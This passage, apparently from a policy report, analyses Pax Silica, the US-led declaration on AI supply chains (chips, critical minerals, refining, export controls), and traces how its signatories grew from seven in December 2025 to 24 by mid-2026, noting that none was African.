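# Pax Silica, the US-led AI supply-chain pact: its 24 signatories, Africa's absence and South Africa's neutrality

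## Chips, minerals and the contest over who supplies AI

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative on the supply chains behind artificial intelligence. Governments join by signing a non-binding declaration, dated 12 December 2025, to cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and infrastructure that AI needs. By August 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Japan, the European Union, India and the United Arab Emirates. None was African, the South African news site TechCentral reported that month. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, would not confirm that the US had ever approached his country, and defended a policy of neutrality. By then South Africa was a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), a Chinese-led body that US officials consider incompatible with Pax Silica.

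South African foreign policy has a tradition of neutrality known as non-alignment, which means staying out of great-power blocs while dealing with all sides. When apartheid ended in 1994, the country joined the Non-Aligned Movement, which has its roots in the Cold War. Non-alignment has never ruled out closer ties with some powers than others. For example, South Africa also belongs to BRICS, alongside China and Russia.

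The two governments courting signatures are competing over compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute depends on a long chain of suppliers, and no country controls every link. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security*, an Australian commentary, traces the chain back from computing power to chips, then to refined minerals, and then to the energy, water, transport and capital that minerals require.

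### From the mine to the data centre

An AI chip starts as quartz. Producers turn it into silicon metal, purify that to semiconductor grade, melt it and form an ingot, which they slice into thin discs called wafers. China made almost 80% of the world's silicon materials in 2025, according to *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026), an annual mineral summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS). That total includes ferrosilicon for steelmaking, so it is a poor guide to who makes the ultra-pure grade. The crucibles that hold the molten silicon need exceptionally clean quartz. The United States is probably the leading source of it because of deposits around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026) describes as more than 99.999% pure.

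Later in the supply chain, gallium goes into specialised chips, germanium into the optical fibre that carries data, and rare earths (a family of metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties) into the magnets in electric motors and electronics. Governments label many such materials critical minerals, meaning they consider them essential to the economy or security and at risk of supply disruption. The label is partly a political choice. When the US government revised its list in November 2025, it added copper, silicon and silver based on a US Geological Survey method, then added uranium, phosphate rock and metallurgical coal after comments from the public and other agencies.

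Mining is spread fairly widely. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 76% of the world's cobalt, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) figure cited by Langford in the mining trade press. *Platinum-Group Metals* (Schulte, 2026) estimates that South Africa mined roughly 120,000 of the world's 170,000 kilograms of platinum in 2025. Platinum-group metals are used in hard disks and some circuits, but their leading use in the United States is in catalytic converters for cars. Refining is far more concentrated than mining. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of 70%, according to an IEA commentary.

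The United States leads at the next stages. *Pax Silica* (Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, 2026), a study from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, divides the chain into twelve stages and identifies which side has the advantage at each. It gives the advantage in chip design to the pact's members, chiefly the United States, Israel and India, and lists the United States alone as the main contributor in the software that turns a design into something a factory can make. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, covers AI chips from four American companies (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) and one Chinese company (Huawei).

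Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. It shipped 48 of them in 2025 and holds about 83% of the wider lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

Most of the important chip factories belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that builds chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of contract chipmaking revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese firm. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including chips for phones and cars, and probably understate TSMC's importance to AI, because SMIC's growth came largely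 from simpler chips, while demand for AI processors kept TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines fully booked.

Next, a packaging plant joins the processor to memory chips, a South Korean speciality, in one high-performance unit. Byrappa and colleagues write that Taiwan dominates advanced packaging. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, finds that Taiwanese and Chinese companies together hold over 70% of the broader market for outsourced packaging and testing. China leads in the final assembly of chips into servers and other electronics.

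The finished servers then need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the AI chips sold so far would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). No foreign supplier dominates this stage as TSMC dominates fabrication, since a data centre takes its power from the local grid or from generators nearby. But the United States has about 75% of the world's data-centre computing power, according to an estimate in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a market note from the bank MUFG. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

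China is therefore strongest at the start of the chain and in assembly, while the United States is strongest in design and at the end of the chain. The hardest manufacturing steps in between happen in Taiwan or depend on Dutch machines. Although Taiwan is a central supplier, it takes part in Pax Silica meetings as a "non-signatory participant".

### Why refining matters more than ore

Ore is rock in which the useful metal may be a tiny fraction. Refining separates that metal and brings it to a purity a factory can use, and a country that only digs must send its rock to someone who can do this. Congo refines almost none of its cobalt. The gap is plain in the figures that the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies collected in BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), most of them from the IEA:

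| Mineral | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 2–8% | 47% |
| Cobalt | 2–8% | 76% |
| Nickel | 2–8% | 31% |
| Graphite | 80% (natural) | 94% (battery grade) |
| Rare earths | 59% | 84% (magnet metals) |

Indonesia refines more nickel than China does, but Chinese-owned firms control about 75% of Indonesia's refining capacity. The mining column also understates China's role, because Chinese companies invested roughly $120 billion in foreign mines between 2023 and 2025.

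Gallium is the clearest case of a metal whose production is concentrated even though its ore is plentiful. It occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 parts per million, and plants recover it as a by-product. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that the world's bauxite contains over a million tons of it, in theory enough for more than a thousand years at the 2025 production rate of about 900 tons a year. Yet China makes 99% of the primary metal. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016, and the United States has recovered none since 1987. Chinese plants can make 1,600 tons a year, far more than they sell, which probably discourages potential competitors.

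Opening mines outside China is therefore only part of a remedy. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026), the rare earth projects planned outside China would have enough refining capacity for only about two-thirds of their expected mine output by 2035, and enough magnet-making capacity for about one-third. The remainder would presumably go to China for processing, as much of it does now. Few suppliers outside China make the equipment for processing rare earths, and they often charge much more and deliver slowly. New American projects and higher Malaysian output did cut China's share of rare earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects arrive on schedule.

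Financing is the harder part, because a new refinery has to compete with established Chinese plants that can sell for less, and lenders want to know who will buy the output. An offtake agreement is a contract to buy a mine's or plant's future production, often signed before construction so that the owner can borrow against it. The Strategist argues that without offtake agreements, price floors or public stockpiles, private investors will stay cautious whatever governments declare. The US Department of Defense has gone furthest in this direction with MP Materials, the operator of the only American rare earth mine, by guaranteeing it $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years.

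Such support looks affordable. According to the IEA, rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, so a carmaker could pay much more for them without noticeably raising the price of a car.

For some minerals, such as high-purity quartz and platinum, the ore itself is scarce. Quartz from deposits that China announced in April 2025 tested at 99.998% purity at best, still short of Spruce Pine's. South Africa holds about 63 million of the world's 76 million kilograms of known platinum-group reserves, and refineries elsewhere cannot replace that ore.

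### How Washington and Beijing have used their positions

Both governments turned their strengths into leverage through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. Officials approve or refuse a sale based on who the buyer is and what the goods are for. A ban is the extreme case, in which they refuse everyone. Licensing is more flexible, and it leaves foreign buyers unsure from month to month whether their supplies will come.

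US export controls restrict the sale to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, such as the B300. The controls bind Nvidia because it is an American company, even though TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Washington also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that American suppliers may not freely sell to, and the first Trump administration used it against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. The controls can't be credited with all of that, since American firms were also buying chips at an extraordinary rate. Controls work better when other suppliers adopt them too. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, said at its launch that members would work on aligning theirs, according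 to Asia Times.

China restricted mineral exports. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, along with antimony and certain superhard materials. It imposed controls on rare earths in April and October 2025 in response to US tariffs, while citing national security, according to the European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025). The April rules required licences for terbium, dysprosium and several other rare earths. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production.

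The October rules went much further. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, they covered all the heavy rare earths, processing equipment and battery technology, and China claimed authority over foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of a component. A factory in Germany or Japan could have needed Beijing's permission to ship its products. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said China had pointed "a bazooka at the supply chains". The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk.

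Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and in November 2025 China suspended the October rules for a year. In exchange, the US Commerce Department suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). China also suspended for a year its ban on gallium and germanium sales. It kept the April licensing system, which was still in force in December 2025 according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), although Beijing had begun giving selected exporters general licences.

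Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, judge that China's restrictions on gallium and germanium caused sharp price swings but gave it no sustained hold over the United States. The trade figures mostly support this. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, at prices about 30% higher, even though the ban applied for a little over ten months of the year. China makes nearly all the world's primary gallium, so much of that metal presumably started there and arrived through third countries. Germanium was harder to obtain. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, estimates that US imports of the metal fell by 67%. Buyers made up part of the loss with germanium dioxide, and combined imports of the two fell by about a quarter.

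Rare earths gave Beijing more leverage. Factories stopped, and Washington shelved a rule it had just issued. Byrappa and colleagues argue that the United States created Pax Silica to avoid this kind of blackmail. The timing fits, since the pact was launched about a month after the truce.

China is now extending the truce for only short periods. On 9 November 2026 it prolonged the suspension of the October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China still bans sales of such goods to the American military.

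## December 2025: what the Pax Silica Declaration says

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, and Australia's Department of Industry published it online the next day as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). It has twelve paragraphs and fewer than 500 words. Each of its 18 sentences has "we" as the subject, so the verbs are a good guide to how much the signatories committed to.

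### The text in order

The Pax Silica Declaration affirms the signatories' shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. It says that this security depends on reliable supply chains and that AI is reorganising the world economy. The signatories expect growth in AI to drive demand for energy, critical minerals, manufacturing, hardware and infrastructure. They declare a "shared vision" of closer partnership on infrastructure, incentives and investment security, a term that usually means screening foreign investment for security risks.

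In the next paragraph, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on eight parts of the technology supply chain: energy, the refining and processing of minerals, transport, advanced manufacturing, chips and compute, communications networks, the most capable AI models, and software. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, a commentary from the think tank Carnegie India, argues that the pact was always more about AI than semiconductors, though much of the Indian press had presented it as a semiconductor club. The commentary counts seven mentions of artificial intelligence in the text and one of semiconductors. The Australian copy mentions artificial intelligence only five times, but the emphasis is still on AI.

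The eight listed areas include mineral refining, where China's lead is largest, but not mining. The list therefore omits the industry of countries that only mine and export ore, although the words "including, but not limited to" mean that mining could still be covered.

The signatories expect to rely heavily on companies. They want to mobilise private industry and combine the strengths of "strategic companies" from their economies, and they support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors. The text's only possible reference to public money is the word "incentives", which could cover subsidies or tax breaks.

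The signatories say that economic security requires them to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They also say they "will endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of technologies behind the AI economy. This is probably the most attractive line for a government deciding whether to join.

On unfair trade, the signatories want to coordinate to protect private investment from overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad below their cost or home price). China is the obvious target, although the text does not name it, as The Korea Times noted in *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025). The signatories also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The word "respective"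 means that each government keeps its own rules.

In the closing paragraphs, the signatories say they intend to strengthen economic and national security cooperation, including through "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices. They also seek to build trusted data centres, cables and communications systems.

The sentences sort as follows:

| Type of sentence | Number | Main verbs | Main subjects |
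|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of belief | 10 | affirm, recognise, believe, understand | AI's importance, dependencies, dumping, protection of technology |
| Intention to cooperate | 7 | declare, encourage, seek, support, intend, pursue | The eight areas, company partnerships, security cooperation, trusted networks |
| Closest to an obligation | 1 | will endeavour | Access to AI technology for trusted partners |

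Even the sentence on access is only a promise to try. The declaration does not define "trusted partner" or say that signing makes a government one. A signatory that failed to get the chips it wanted would struggle to show that anyone had broken a promise. The wording also does not exclude countries that have not signed.

The European Commission evidently wanted a firmer assurance than the declaration gave. Before the EU joined in 2026, the Commission told member states that it would ask Washington to confirm access to advanced chips without export restrictions, according to *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, from the Brussels news service Agence Europe. It based that request on an EU–US joint statement of August 2025, not on the declaration.

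Bhandari is more hopeful about the same sentence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put India in a second tier of countries that could get advanced chips only under licence. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May. Bhandari sees the access pledge as a complete reversal, with no licensing requirement attached so far. The declaration does not impose such a requirement, but it does not exempt anyone from one either, so American export controls apply to signatories as before.

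### A harsher version

A different text was also in circulation. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed it as the complete declaration. It includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, and its language is harsher in several places:

| Text in NE Global | Text that Australia published |
|---|---|
| "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
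| "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| undue control "by countries or entities of concern" | undue control, by anyone |
| "only trusted information networks" | "trusted information networks" |

This was probably an earlier draft, since the same article wrongly lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signers. If so, the negotiators removed Trump's name and most of the phrases directed at China. Removing "only" may have made the biggest practical difference. A government with Huawei equipment in its telecoms network can sign the published text without much trouble, but it could hardly have committed to building only trusted networks, free from the control of countries of concern.

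The official copies also differ by a word or two. Australia's copy has the signatories "cooperating on" investment security, while the copy Japan's foreign ministry released with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) has them "enhancing" it. Japan's copy has signature lines and is probably the final one. Lithuania's government considered a text with the same wording, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, in September 2026, so later signatories appear to have received the same terms as the founders.

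### What the text leaves out

The declaration does not state its legal status, but it is worded as a political statement, with no "shall" or "must" and no mention of ratification or entry into force. The Government of Lithuania told its ministers that the declaration is not a treaty and creates no rights or obligations under international or national law. The European Commission called it "not legally binding" and added that joining would not affect the EU's export controls, its screening of foreign investment or its freedom to regulate.

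The declaration also does not create an organisation. It provides for no secretariat, budget, voting rules or schedule of meetings. The State Department later set up a separate Pax Fund, whose *Questions and Answers* for applicants limit assistance to countries on an American list.

The declaration does not explain how a government joins, what would qualify it or who decides. The closest it comes to a criterion for membership is the word "trusted", which it repeats but does not define. It sets no penalties for signatories that ignore it and no procedure for leaving.

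The declaration does not prevent signatories from joining other bodies, including those led by China. Its passages on dependencies and trusted networks concern suppliers and equipment, not membership of organisations. The American demand that governments choose came in mid-2026 and is not part of the declaration.

### Who came to Washington, and why

The State Department hosted the founding summit, and Jacob Helberg chaired it. The signing came first, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the "Pax Silica Summit"* (2025). The seven signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan sent a senior deputy foreign minister, South Korea a vice foreign minister and Singapore a permanent secretary from its digital ministry.

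The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part but did not sign until 2026. A State Department fact sheet credited Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, with "guest contributions". Early commentaries often confuse these groups. *Pax Silica Can It Stop China*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, counts the Emirates as a founding signatory. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* counts the Netherlands as one.

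In *Fireside Discussion*, an event at CSIS, another Washington think tank, Helberg explained the choice of countries in terms of industry. He described Pax Silica as a coalition of the world's most technologically advanced economies, bringing together countries with advanced chipmaking industries, and noted that Singapore makes 10% of the world's semiconductors. Japan and South Korea clearly fit this description, but Australia does not, since its main contribution is minerals.

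Taiwan fits the declaration better than anyone but had not signed it. At a press briefing on 16 December, Helberg rejected the idea that Washington had sidelined Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025). He said Taiwan had taken part in the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, but Washington did not want to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei. That reason is not convincing on its own, because Washington also had extensive economic talks with Japan, and the two had signed a joint statement on them the day before the summit. Diplomatic caution probably played a part. When a reporter asked whether Taiwan could become a full participant, Helberg asked for room for "sensitive conversations".

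Helberg also assigned the follow-up to American embassies and consulates, according to *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* on the news aggregator Particle.news. AllMind AI's *Pax Silica Initiative*, an automated summary of the announcement, adds that diplomats were to identify infrastructure projects and coordinate economic-security practices with their host governments. It found no funding or timetable. Both are weak sources for an official instruction, but they agree, and the instruction would make sense for an initiative with no staff of its own.

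Helberg described a much firmer agreement than the declaration. Asia Times reported that he told Politico the group would be to the AI age "what the G7 was to the industrial age", and that it "commits us to a process" covering export controls, investment screening and dumping. He also wanted to block China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad, by stopping China from buying ports and major highways. The signed text does not mention export controls, ports or highways, and it sets out no process. Helberg may have been describing what the governments discussed, or what he hoped they would do next. His remarks are evidence of American aims, but not of what the other six governments had accepted.

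### Supporters and critics of the design

The best argument for Pax Silica is that its members' weaknesses are connected. A new chip factory is of limited use if its materials still come from a refinery in China, and a new refinery needs power, transport and customers. The Strategist calls treating all this as one problem a real advance on earlier schemes. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* adds a diplomatic benefit. Earlier American programmes dealt with each layer of the supply chain separately, so India, Singapore and the Emirates were favoured partners in some areas but second-tier customers for AI chips. A single framework could avoid that kind of insult.

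The text partly supports this case, since the eight areas cover most of the chain, which few earlier agreements had tried to do. But the signatories list the areas without connecting them. For example, they do not link access to chips with investment in refining, or settle who will refine, who will manufacture and who will buy. The Strategist also warns that without a division of labour the group could discuss everything but deliver little.

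The Strategist also gives the declaration too much credit when it describes Pax Silica as unusually frank about economic coercion and prices driven down by subsidies. The word "coercive" is in the harsher version but not in the signed one, and neither mentions subsidies.

Critics mainly complain that the declaration provides no means of achieving its aims. On the day of the signing, Energy Daily reported that Washington was vague about the practical details. Bean, who works on technology policy at the think tank ORF America, found no private projects, specific incentives or mechanisms for working together, and heard from officials and experts that the preparations had been extremely rushed. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, concludes in *Pax Silica: alliances, frontier and markets in the geopolitics of the chip* that the declaration neither creates nor dismantles any policy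 instrument and serves mainly as a political signal. Australia was already party to more than 30 agreements on minerals, technology and economic security, according to The Strategist, so it did not need another statement of shared purpose.

Judging by the text alone, the critics are right. A supporter could reply that a short, non-binding declaration is quick to sign and that governments can negotiate the details later. The Strategist makes a similar argument, calling Pax Silica an "enabling framework" that gives governments political cover to attempt difficult things. This is a fair defence of the declaration as a first step, but the initiative's value would then depend almost entirely on later projects.

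A harder problem is that chip factories, mineral processing and undersea cables are often investments of five to ten years, while, as Bean notes, the Trump administration had about three years left. The declaration is non-binding, so the next president would not have to follow it. Bean proposes that the United States take on commitments of its own, such as a 20-year contract for the US Department of Defense to buy gallium from a plant in Canada or Australia. Unlike the declaration, such an offtake agreement would be enforceable.

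Critics also doubted that Washington would follow its own advice. In the week of the summit, it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, powerful processors a step behind its best, to approved customers in China in return for a 25% fee. CEPA quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security summing up the American position as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Helberg defended the sales at a press briefing as a way to keep the American lead in innovation while spreading American technology, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. In the fuller rationale given by the Elcano analysis, income from older chips pays for the next generation and keeps China six to eighteen months behind.

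The declaration does not forbid the H200 sales, because the signatories agreed only on the importance of cooperating to enforce their respective policies. For the same reason, if Washington asked another signatory, such as Japan or South Korea, to stop selling something to China, that country could refuse without breaching the text.

Analysts also disagreed about how members were chosen. The Atlantic Council thinks Washington chose countries for what they could contribute, including Australia's minerals, British and Israeli chip design and, later, Gulf energy and capital. CEPA suspects that political alignment mattered more, because Germany, France and Italy were left out despite their substantial chip industries. The Atlantic Council's explanation is hard to disprove, since almost any rich country has something to offer an AI supply chain. It also fits India's case poorly. The Elcano analysis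 attributed India's exclusion to its lack of cutting-edge industry, but India signed in February 2026, before its industry could have changed much.

More importantly, Elcano argues that Pax Silica separates allies from clients, who can still buy American chips and AI services but would come after allies in a crisis. The declaration contains no such rule, so Elcano is predicting how Washington would behave. The prediction is plausible, since a government short of chips would probably supply its allies first even without a written commitment.

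The Atlantic Council identifies a gap that matters more to mining countries: Pax Silica's members depend on non-members for many of their raw materials, and Australia and India cannot supply enough to replace them. The Atlantic Council proposes a fund to build refineries in the countries where the minerals are, so that they do more than export ore. The declaration has nothing like this, although refining is one of its eight areas. The Atlantic Council also wants common technical standards and easier movement of skilled workers, neither of which the declaration mentions.

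After a second summit in June 2026, Bean was more favourable in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* than he had been in December, though he acknowledged the criticism that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. One of his original requests was a mechanism for admitting new members. The declaration did not provide one, so Washington handled admissions through private talks with individual governments. At the 16 December briefing, Helberg said he expected to announce several new members in the first quarter of 2026.

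## January to August 2026: how seven signatories became 24

Four governments joined Pax Silica in the first quarter of 2026, much as Helberg had predicted, and three more had signed by early May. Ten signed in one week in June, around the time of a second summit in Washington, bringing the total to 24.

| Date | New signatory | Main strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Minerals (Australia), chip design (Israel, UK, US), chemicals and optics (Japan), chipmaking (Singapore, South Korea) | 7 |
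| 12 January 2026 | Qatar | Energy, capital | 8 |
| 14 January | United Arab Emirates | Energy, capital, data centres | 9 |
| 20 February | India | Chip designers, mineral processing | 10 |
| 17 March | Sweden | Telecoms equipment | 11 |
| 16 April | Finland | Telecoms equipment | 12 |
| 16 or 17 April | Philippines | Nickel and other minerals, industrial land | 13 |
| 6 May | Norway | Sovereign wealth fund, minerals | 14 |
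| 23 June | European Union | Single market, common trade policy | 15 |
| 23 June | Germany | Chip factories, industrial machinery | 16 |
| 23 June | Greece | Shipping, ports | 17 |
| By 25 June | Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | 18 |
| 25–26 June | Argentina | Lithium, copper | 19 |
| 25–26 June | Chile | Copper, lithium | 20 |
| 25–26 June | Costa Rica | Electronics manufacturing | 21 |
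| 25–26 June | El Salvador | No major role in the chip supply chain | 22 |
| 25–26 June | Kazakhstan | Uranium and other minerals | 23 |
| 25–26 June | Panama | Canal, ports | 24 |
| 31 July (reported) | Italy | Chip factories, machinery | 25 |

The signatories have these strengths but have not pledged them to the pact. Norway's signature, for example, did not commit its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, to invest anything. Helberg clearly hoped the fund would invest. He said its capital and Norway's mineral reserves were important, according to GovConExec, a news site for US government contractors.

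The early joiners filled gaps in the founding group. Qatar, which MeriTalk counts as the eighth signatory, and the United Arab Emirates have cheap energy and money to invest. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026) credits India with chip design talent, capacity to process critical minerals, and political weight as a member of the Quad, which also includes the United States, Japan and Australia. Sweden and Finland are home to Ericsson and Nokia, the main Western alternatives to Huawei in telecoms networks.

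In February the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed replacing periodic audits of its advanced American chips with cryptographic tracking, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The system would show continuously where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 presented it as a model for other Pax Silica countries, and it is presumably meant to ease American fears that chips sold to the Gulf could end up in China.

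Qatar's signature was diplomatically significant because its relations with Israel, another signatory, are deeply hostile. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Helberg said the two had never before signed the same document under one framework, and took this as proof that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". A less flattering reading is that both could sign because the declaration obliged neither to do anything for the other.

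### Ten signatures in one week

The State Department held the second summit on 25 and 26 June at the US Institute of Peace in Washington. Officials from at least two dozen countries attended, along with technology executives and investors. Part of the jump in signatories was due to timing, since the summit gave governments a deadline and an audience for signing.

Four of the ten new signatories were European. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU, Germany and Greece signed at about the same time, and the Netherlands signed by 25 June. The Commission's decision probably made it easier for national governments to sign, although Sweden and Finland had already done so. In the Netherlands, officials and industry representatives worried that further limits on sales to China would hurt ASML, but signing did not oblige the Dutch to tighten their export controls.

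The other six were Kazakhstan and the first five signatories from Latin America: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Most of these countries are useful for minerals such as copper or for shipping, as with the Panama Canal, rather than for advanced technology. The group no longer fitted Helberg's December description of a coalition of technological leaders. After June, the lack of a chip industry could not by itself explain a country's absence from the pact.

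Washington also offered projects to two of the newcomers. At the summit, Helberg announced a cargo-tracking scheme that would start in Panama and plans for a joint "economic security zone" in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. Neither project appears in the declaration, but they gave both governments a practical reason to sign. The United States had reason to hurry. It was trying to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths rapidly, according to a Financial Times report cited in Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

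Helberg denied that the initiative served only American interests. As evidence, he told the Financial Times that Israel and the Emirates had used American technology to build successful technology sectors of their own. They are odd examples for a mining or shipping country to follow, because Israel had a strong chip design industry and the Emirates had plenty of capital long before Pax Silica.

El Salvador's admission is the hardest to explain by industry, which gives some support to the suspicion at CEPA that political alignment mattered more than technology. Bean records a related complaint that the group excludes important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

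### Why the counts differ

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the best account of the total. It names the ten parties that joined in June and counts 24 signatories in all. The State Department had announced ten new signatories that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Adding these to the 14 that had signed by May gives 24.

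The 24 signatories were 23 countries and the European Union. The Indian news agency IANS was off by one when it reported "24 member countries" in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The signatories came from four continents, or five if North and South America count separately, and none was from Africa.

Several other totals date from a week when members were still joining. Jewish Insider reported nine new parties and a total of 22. Nine additions bring the total to 22 without the EU and 23 with it, and El Salvador was not yet on the list. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of 25 June. It omits Chile, El Salvador and Panama, which bring the total to 24.

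GovConExec called Norway the 15th signatory in May, but the dated signatures make it the 14th, probably because some lists wrongly counted the Netherlands as a member from December. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau named the Netherlands among the new signatories in June, which should confirm that it was not a member in December.

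Some online lists also show Paraguay and Portugal signing on 26 June. Neither is among the ten that Tanner and colleagues name, and including them would raise the June total to 26. Whoever compiled those lists may have confused the declaration with a separate statement on AI policy that governments signed at the same summit.

Italy accounts for the last difference between the counts. At the summit, Helberg suggested that it would join soon. According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, Rome confirmed that it would take part after a few days of uncertainty caused by diplomatic tensions. Italy reportedly signed on 31 July. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, lists 25 signatories by August, which is consistent with Italy having signed. TechCentral's August figure of 24 was correct for the summit but probably one short by the time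 it was published.

Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. As of August, this is right about the 24 countries (including Italy) and the European Union, but not about Taiwan.

### Taiwan and the observers

Taiwan had still not signed the declaration by August 2026. It endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement, according to Tanner and colleagues. This was probably a diplomatic workaround, because most of the signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state. It spared them from signing next to Taiwan, while Washington still got the endorsement of the world's most important chipmaker.

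Taiwan does not seem to have lost much by staying off the list. In the summer, the State Department named it a priority economy for Pax Silica assistance, alongside countries that had signed. But Taiwan's bargaining position is unusual, because the other members cannot build an AI supply chain without TSMC. That gives them strong reason to include Taiwan on whatever terms it can accept. A country that exports ore could not count on the same treatment.

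Other governments took part more loosely. Tanner and colleagues count more than twelve "affiliate" countries at the June summit. Estonia became an observer on 25 June. Its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) describes this status as an opportunity for closer cooperation on hardware, critical minerals and energy infrastructure. The declaration does not mention observers or affiliates, so what they may attend or receive depends on Washington.

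### The AI Opportunity Statement

Governments at the June summit could also sign a second text drafted by the United States, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (AI Opportunity Statement). Japan's foreign ministry published the text, which is about a page long and sets out three priorities.

First, the signers support "pro-innovation" regulation, meant to encourage investment and let companies and citizens "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". Second, they plan to work together on energy, critical minerals, skills and semiconductors, including through joint research. They will also explore jointly exporting their "AI stack", the chips, networks, models and software that a country needs to use AI. Third, they want to support private industry by making it easier for venture capital to cross borders, and they intend to back partnerships on data centres,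 wider access to compute, and both open and closed AI models.

The statement overlaps with the Pax Silica Declaration on minerals, energy and chips. They differ mainly in what else they cover:

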